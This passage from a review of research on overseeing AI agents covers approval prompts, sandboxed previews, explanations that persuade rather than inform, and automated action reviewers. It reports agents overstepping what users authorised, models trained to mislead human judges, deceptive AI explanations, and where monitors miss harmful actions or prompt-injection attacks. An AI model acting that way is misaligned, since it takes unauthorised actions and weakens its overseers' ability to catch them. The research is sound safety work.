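| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

People who accepted wrong answers often defended them by saying the process was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps seemed logical. But a good plan can still fail because the agent reads the wrong price in one step, and a flowchart hides that sort of detail. If most errors happen this way, a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because wrong answers come with one almost as often as right answers do.

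The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so a requirement could be ticked when it hadn't been met. The checklist was therefore not an independent record of effects, and its advantage probably came from showing people what to verify. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, and some tasks may have been easier than others. The three detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, which is too few to establish a ranking.

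Participants also needed to see the process. One found an error because the flowchart lacked a step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. Those who saw only the requirements often felt lost and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and two with the citations.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this design and others with the ordinary display. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new design and 73 per cent with the ordinary display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were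 more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

With so few people, the intervals are wide. The results are compatible with no change in speed, and the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. People could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. Still, the combination is worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed. In the invoice experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked consequence than with the log, possibly because the statements in the linked consequence were always true, while some of the ticks repeated an agent's mistake.

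A similar problem arose with spreadsheets, where a reviewer who sees only a total may not be able to tell whether its formula leaves out a row. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first built an agent that paused at each step, described it and highlighted the cells it changed. Four of the eight people who tried it said that this hid how the agent had computed the values. The next version, PISTA, therefore showed the formulas and the data they used.

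Sixteen people compared PISTA with an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they reported more involvement in the work and caught errors that Sabouri and colleagues believe a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. A reviewer can see from the formula how the agent produced the number, without having to trust the agent's explanation.

### When to ask, and about what

A reviewer who checks only at the end has a long record to search, while one who approves every step may save little effort. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use existing agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the screen. In one travel booking, the list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. People usually compared the final result with what they wanted and, if it looked wrong, read through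 the steps from the beginning.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated when a check would save time. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is right 87.5 per cent of the time will complete eight steps without error only about a third of the time. Suppose that a person has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The expected time to a correct finish is then

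check at *j* + P(no error) × time from *j* + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (find, correct and redo + time from *m* − 1)

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Checking later means fewer interruptions, but errors take longer to find and more work has to be repeated. A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that give the lowest total. It can ask for more checks around steps where the agent is less reliable.

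In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule cut the average time for a task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5 per cent), compared with a single check at the end. It reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Individual checks were also 38 per cent shorter, because people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

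The schedule minimises time rather than missed harm. It depends on people being able to tell whether a step they check is right, and on the agent being able to redo a wrong one. Even in the small opening study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Redoing a step cannot restore a deleted file, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

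Yan tested whether people could make some decisions before the agent started, by setting rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The agent attempted 245 actions that the 35 people with rules had not requested. Their rules blocked 31 and let 15 run automatically. People were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so 148 of the 245 (60 per cent) went ahead. When people reviewed every action by hand, 40 per cent of unrequested actions went ahead.

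After adjustment, the group with rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that reviewed everything, by 20.1 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The result was similar without the people whom Yan added after random assignment. Another 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for human attention. Seven of the ten were unrequested. If the rarity of bad requests were the main problem, that high share should have helped, but people still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions.

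Everyone in Yan's experiment saw a plain description of the action, with the amount, recipient or data involved. They could see, for example, that the agent was about to buy a $25 lounge pass, but the prompt didn't show whether this was part of the task. Some people may have decided they wanted the pass. Others may have forgotten what they had asked for. Repeating the request on the screen, as Hossain and colleagues do with the user's restriction, might help them, but Yan didn't test this.

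A firmer rule would have prevented some of the approvals. Both actions that read private data were unrequested, so a "never" rule for private data would have stopped them without interfering with the task. Ten of the 35 people chose that rule and 23 chose to be asked. But across all four categories, firm rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. People felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

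### Running the action before deciding

These screens depend on knowing an action's effect, and often the surest way to learn it is to run the action somewhere harmless. A dry run like Git's does this for one command, but many programs have no such option. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes a system that works for shell commands in general. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Before each command, the system saves the container's state. It then runs the command, traces the files and processes the command touches, and reports these effects to an approver. The system keeps the result if the approver agrees and restores the saved state otherwise.

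The command runs only once, so the approver judges its recorded effect instead of a forecast. Unlike with Git's dry run, nothing can change between the preview and the deletion, at least for files inside the container.

*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes a different kind of preview, in which the agent simulates several courses of action and shows them to the user. This could help people choose between plans, but the agent writes the simulation, so it is still part of the agent's account.

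A test environment can also give false results. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated business database that ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled one in a filter received every record and proceeded as if the filter had worked. The database also returned an empty list instead of an error when it couldn't interpret a query. The researchers discarded or invalidated 51 runs. Their ordinary tests missed the most serious fault, which they found by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent.

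*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a way to review changes to a person's actual files. It introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. The agent sees its changes as though they had happened, but YoloFS keeps them in a staging area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. If the agent ran `git clean -f -d -x` on the project folder, the `measurements` directory would vanish from its view but remain on the disk. The user would see the directory listed as deleted, which a Git diff would not show.

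YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one. OpenAI's Codex asked for approval in all 11, but its prompts showed the command and not the hidden effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the files in eight tasks, without being told to look for it.

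In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a person could have rejected them. But the test used no human reviewers, and the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, a person might have to find one bad deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes.

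Staging also reduced the number of prompts. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. YoloFS lets the agent change project files freely because the user can undo the changes, and prompts the user mainly when the agent needs access to something outside the project. Its prompts name the file instead of the command, so a refusal also covers other commands that would open the same file.

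### What undo can't reach

Restoring files or a container may not undo every effect of an action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into three groups: reversible, such as clearing a draft; compensatable, such as sending a mistaken notice that a second message can correct; and irreversible, such as completing a payment. Its interface previews what an undo would restore and marks the effects that would remain. This is useful because an undo button can make an action look safer than it is.

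Reading a secret is irreversible even though it changes no file. YoloFS therefore prompts for approval before the agent reads sensitive locations. The container system in *"Shall We Approve?"* turns off outgoing network access but still reports where a command tried to connect and which files the process had read beforehand. An approver can see an attempted leak before any data leaves. But a command that needs a reply from the server may stop early, and the trace can't show what it would have done next.

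A system can also hold back an irreversible effect until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (2026) tested this on a workflow that sends emails, interrupting it in five ways, such as a tool failure or a late veto, with 100 trials of each. A system that sent the emails and tried to compensate afterwards sent unwanted ones under four of the five interruptions. Atomix sent no unwanted emails and still delivered all 500 valid ones. But it relies on irreversible effects being classified correctly in advance. When the researchers deliberately misclassified them, 60 per cent of the interrupted emails were sent.

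Undoing only part of what happened can create new problems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that takes an outside action, such as making a payment, after a saved point. Returning the system to that point erases the agent's record of the payment but not the payment itself, so the agent may pay again. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), undoing only the file edits can leave a running program holding file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any kind of rollback.

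When the staged change is to a program's own code, reviewers have only a diff to judge, however long they hold the change back, unless someone runs the new code on realistic inputs.

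## Experiments on whether explanations improve judgement or only raise trust

None of the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues compared included an argument for approving the action, though agents usually supply one. Experiments on AI explanations are the closest evidence on how such an argument affects people's judgement, but in most of them participants judge whether an answer is right, not whether an action should go ahead.

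### Persuading people and informing them

An explanation helps people judge an AI only if it raises their acceptance of right answers by more than their acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose that people judge 200 answers, half of them right:

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The explanation leads people to accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. They make 120 correct judgements out of 200 with or without it, so it hasn't helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

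Overall accuracy can hide this. If a share *r* of the answers is right, and acceptance rises by Δ*R* for right answers and Δ*W* for wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = *r* × Δ*R* − (1 − *r*) × Δ*W*

When the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the same explanation raises people's accuracy from 60 to 72 per cent, because they accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong. But they also accept 55 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 40 per cent, and that increase is what matters to an overseer worried about rare harmful actions.

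People's reported trust is no substitute for these two rates. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. One can change without a significant change in the other. This happened in a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links an AI's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly.

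### An earlier dispute

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite this result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They also cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations from language models had the same effect. In Kim's study, people relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the AI's explanation was inconsistent.

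One possible reason is that people don't evaluate what an explanation says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes a study that found people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence". If so, a bad explanation raises trust nearly as much as a good one. In the same study, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the displays they liked and trusted least.

By contrast, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier. The two findings are compatible if people use an explanation to check the answer when checking takes little effort, and treat it as a sign of competence when it doesn't. Experiments with newer language models give some support to this interpretation, but the evidence is mixed.

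### Eight science problems and five displays

Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking hard. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

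- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, which is closest to what the largest AI companies show their users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also by DeepSeek V3

| Display | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
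|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| For and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an informative explanation should do. Even one-sided explanations raised acceptance by about 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative". Both were persuasive, since they raised overall acceptance, but the larger increases for right answers suggest that they were also informative.

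Sensitivity, which measures how well people separate two kinds of case, follows the same pattern. It works out at about 0.16 standard deviations with the answer alone, 0.44 with the one-sided explanation, 0.54 with arguments for and against, and 0.57 with the trace. The trace helped people separate the cases, but it also made them more willing to accept answers in general.

Two other claims by Palod and colleagues fit their figures poorly. They say that only showing arguments for and against an answer led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did this too. They also warn that explanations create "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation.

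The sample is too small to settle much. Each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements by about 25 people, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for the comparisons. If all the judgements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers would run from about 2 to 27 points. For the two-sided arguments' effect on acceptance of wrong answers, it would run from a 21-point reduction to a 7-point increase. The true intervals are probably wider, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The trace and the two-sided arguments each raised accuracy by 6.6 points, but this could also be chance.

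### Arguments for and against

The two-sided format remains attractive for overseers because participants who saw it accepted wrong answers least often, and wrongly approving an action can do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides.

A weakness of the format is that the model had to write objections to every answer, including the right ones. Readers therefore couldn't treat the presence of an objection as evidence that an answer was wrong, and had to judge whether the objection was a good one. In a printed example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The objections listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the AI's solution.

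A useful objection gives the reader something to check. For the command `git clean -f -d -x`, one might be "This folder may contain ignored files that exist nowhere else", which a dry run could confirm in seconds. If every permission prompt carried a generic warning instead, people would probably soon stop reading it, as they do with other repeated messages.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanation after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 got there. An agent's later explanation of its own work could be just as satisfying and have as little to do with how it chose its actions.

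People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent). It isn't clear whether finding a trace helpful led people to accept the answer or the reverse, because people may call a trace helpful when it supports what they already believe.

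Explanations also seemed to help more when people couldn't judge the answer themselves. Accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 58.9 per cent with the trace among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, compared with 80.0 and 63.6 per cent among those who said they knew the answer immediately. These subgroups are small, but the second result is a reason not to assume that more explanation is harmless for experts.

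### Reasoning that people can check

The clearest success for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with suggested answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the suggestions were right. Some participants also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, an expert's explanation from the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, or the model's estimated probability for each option.

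| Display | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a suggestion, a participant had to reject it and choose the right answer. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people correct wrong suggestions and follow good ones. The group that saw these explanations was the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60 per cent. But each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues print identical test statistics for corrections and for accuracy, one of which is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

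The result was very different for visual puzzles, where explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the picture. Accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, then dipped to 48.8 per cent with the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

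In a separate comparison with 20 people per display, those who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities. The differences between displays were not quite statistically significant.

The contrast between the two tasks may be due to the effort needed to check an explanation. A reader can compare each step of a logical explanation with the passage on the screen, but an explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader must then match to the picture. The models and participants also differed, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

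Making reasoning easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format that divided a model's solutions to school-level word problems into self-contained steps with clickable links between them. The 37 people who used this format rated it as more useful and easier to use than the 43 who read ordinary reasoning rated theirs. But they judged 62 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 per cent in the other group, and the difference was not significant. The reformatted solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout.

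An overseer may know something that the AI doesn't, as the developer knows about the instrument readings. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied this situation by giving people an important piece of information and telling them that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3 per cent of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7 per cent when they saw extensive reasoning. The increase is modest, but these people had a specific reason to overrule the AI. The similar figures for brief and extensive reasoning suggest that people were responding mostly to the presence of an explanation.

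### Missing steps and a confident tone

The description "Remove leftover build files" was misleading because of what it left out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice that kind of flaw. They had GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, write reasoning about moral situations shown in a picture and a short text. They left some examples intact and edited the others to skip an important step, include a contradiction or invent a detail. Each of the 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

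| Reasoning | Said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were much worse at noticing missing steps, even though they were told to look for errors. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to work out what is missing. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planted errors, omissions were the most common fault. People who missed an error agreed with the AI's verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read intact reasoning.

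The experimenters also varied the tone of the reasoning, hedging it with words such as "might" and "perhaps" or making it confident with words such as "clearly" and "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. Their agreement and reported trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

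The tone figures seem to include the intact reasoning, because their average is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the average for the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms on it. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps, the flaw that people were already worst at noticing. Hedging isn't evidence of accuracy, and an agent that learned to hedge everything would give the overseer no useful signal.

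### Explanations written to deceive

An AI can also give reasons for a false claim. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI Systems* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed data from 1,192 of the 1,199 people they recruited. For each of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, participants gave a rating from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which is several generations older than today's models.

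The version published in 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, reports results for 589 people who rated headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Explanations were less persuasive when their conclusions didn't follow from their premises.

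Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and the difference may reflect people's starting ratings rather than better arguments. If someone already leans towards the truth, an honest explanation can move their rating only a little further, while a deceptive one can move it across most of the scale. The researchers also selected the most relevant and coherent explanations, so the results may not apply to typical ones.

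The trivia results need extra caution. One printed example treats the explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange as deceptive, but the explanation is correct.

Later studies with better models have mostly looked at honest mistakes rather than deception. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and others in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. The LSAT result shows that explanations don't always have this effect. But the ChatGPT-5 explanations in that study were sincere attempts at a question that readers could work through themselves, whereas a deceptive explanation can be written to avoid visible gaps in the argument.

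### Training a model to win approval

Training on human approval might also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers a model produced before and after such training. They report that the training didn't improve the model at the tasks but made people accept its wrong answers more often, by 24.1 per cent for questions about long stories and 18.3 per cent for programs.

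Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

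When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned very little. They re-ran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests with people, so they have not shown that the effect on human judges was not real. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators often don't have time to read long documents.

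Whether the missing story was a fault or a realistic feature, a judge without it is like an overseer who reads an agent's rationale without seeing the effect. Training with the story available made the answers more accurate, which fits Lang and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who see only part of what happened. But Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both the model and its judge, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge.

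Judging effects also requires care. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This was a very limited measure of effect, and people still became more likely to accept faulty programs.

In a more direct successor, *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues varied when the judgement took place. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had worked out what the customer would buy and whether the product met their needs. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer had it, the assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained on simulated outcomes said that none did.

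A language model played the customer and gave all the ratings during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants with 200 people. The one trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 before people learned whether the product met their needs and 2.65 afterwards. The other scored 3.69 and 3.71. With the first assistant, 64 per cent of people regretted their decision, compared with 23 per cent with the second. The two assistants' ratings were almost equal until people saw the outcome, so ratings at the end of the conversation would not have shown which was better.

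This is good evidence for including effects in the training signal, at least where someone can simulate them well. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can be imperfect as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, because then the assistant can't raise its score by making the outcome sound better. But a shopping decision has one short step and a clear requirement, and they acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

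### From answers to actions

None of these experiments asked people to approve an agent's commands or code changes, which differs from checking an answer. An integral has the same value whatever explanation comes with it, but whether deleting `measurements` is harmful depends on what the user wanted. A stated reason could therefore be more useful for judging an action than for judging an answer, provided that the overseer can compare it with the user's request.

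Overseers can also often check more than the participants in these studies could. Palod and colleagues chose problems that people couldn't verify, while an overseer can use a dry run or a working test to find out what a command does without following any argument. But participants could see the whole integral on the screen, whereas the fact that makes a deletion harmful may be in the folder and not in the agent's explanation. Reading the explanation more closely wouldn't reveal that fact, so the poor detection of missing steps is especially relevant here.

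The largest difference is probably the base rate. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, and in several of the experiments it was wrong about half the time. Suppose reviewers at a permission prompt could tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as Palod's participants could tell wrong answers from right ones, but approved 97 per cent of harmless actions. If their suspicion followed a bell curve, they would miss about 96 per cent of harmful actions with no explanation, 91 per cent with arguments for and against, and 90 per cent with a reasoning trace. An explanation that clearly improves judgement in an experiment can therefore still leave a reviewer who expects to approve almost everything missing about nine in ten harmful actions.

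A direct test would always show the command and its predicted effect, and vary only the agent's stated reason. Only a few of the requests would be harmful. The test would also need a group that saw no reason, because without one researchers couldn't tell whether a good reason had helped people or a bad one had misled them.

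## Automated reviewers with the agent's reasoning shown or withheld

Researchers can test automated reviewers by keeping an agent's actions exactly the same and changing or removing only its reasoning, which they have rarely done with people. A model can judge the same record with and without the reasoning, and the first judgment doesn't affect the second. People remember arguments they have already read, so experiments on them need separate groups, which are often small.

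These tests bear on human oversight because text that explains an action can also make a bad action look acceptable, both to people and to automated reviewers. But the size of this effect on a model is a poor guide to its size in people. Automated reviewers read every request in full and don't tire, which is part of why Claude Code's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. They also know less than a developer, who knows what they meant by "tidy the project folder" and may remember the instrument readings, while a model has to work out both from text.

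### Taking out the agent's side of the conversation

Claude Code's reviewer sees none of the agent's prose. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action can pass through five steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project folder. These go ahead without review.
2. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, software removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its tool calls and the outputs of its tools. The user's messages and the exact tool calls remain.
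3. A model makes a quick decision to block or allow the action, under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If it decides to block, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing. It checks the action against rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

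When the agent asks to run `git clean -f -d -x`, the reviewer therefore sees the developer's request and the command, but not the description "Remove leftover build files".

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It wants the reviewer to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". It removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually enter through them, for example in a web page the agent has read.

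The reviewer still has to predict what a command will do. It is instructed to look beyond the command's wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer examines the script, which is part of an earlier tool call. But if the script was already in the project, as with `npm run analyze`, the agent would learn its contents from a tool output, and the reviewer doesn't receive tool outputs.

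Anthropic compared this design with two others on a set of real mistakes by its agents. The reviewer performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more chance to influence the reviewer. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

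The user's words were therefore useful in a way the agent's were not. However, Anthropic gives no figures for the two alternatives. It also added the messages and the outputs at the same time, so the outputs alone may have caused the drop.

### Seeing the danger and misjudging consent

Anthropic tested the final design on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised.

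| | Quick decision alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second, slower decision removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick decision caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

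In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. The user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the new one.

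Withholding the agent's prose can't prevent this kind of error, because the misleading evidence is in the user's own messages. A human overseer who wrote the request has an advantage because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that for someone who checks every action carefully, the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the action's target, reach or risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Code let through 81.0 per cent of the harmful ones, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which the fixed rules allow without review.

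Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did evaluate, it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. It blocked harmful actions slightly less often than harmless ones, so its decisions on these cases were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases, and they don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17 per cent.

The exemption for project files has a further weakness. Anthropic justifies it by saying that people can review such edits through version control, but Git doesn't track the instrument readings, so a diff wouldn't show a change to them.

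### A reviewer that sees the agent's updates

OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, receives most of this material. Besides the user's messages and the relevant tool calls, it gets tool outputs and the agent's updates to the user, but not the hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI says it can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. A reviewer with this ability could list the project folder and find the readings.

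Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published OpenAI's test results:

| | Claude Code's reviewer | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Shown |
| Tool outputs | Withheld | Relevant ones shown |
| Hidden reasoning trace | Withheld | Withheld |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
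| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

These figures don't show which design is better. The companies used different models and test cases, and Auto-review considers only actions that would cross the sandbox's limits. The 0.9 per cent is also an uncertain measure of false alarms. People approve many requests by reflex, so some requests that Auto-review refused may have deserved refusal.

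OpenAI also tested Auto-review on artificial cases in which hostile text had redirected the agent. Auto-review refused 99.3 per cent of the cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2 per cent of a wider set that also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not very serious. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, such attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model under Auto-review and never against Claude models in auto mode. But they almost never succeeded against Claude models without a reviewer either.

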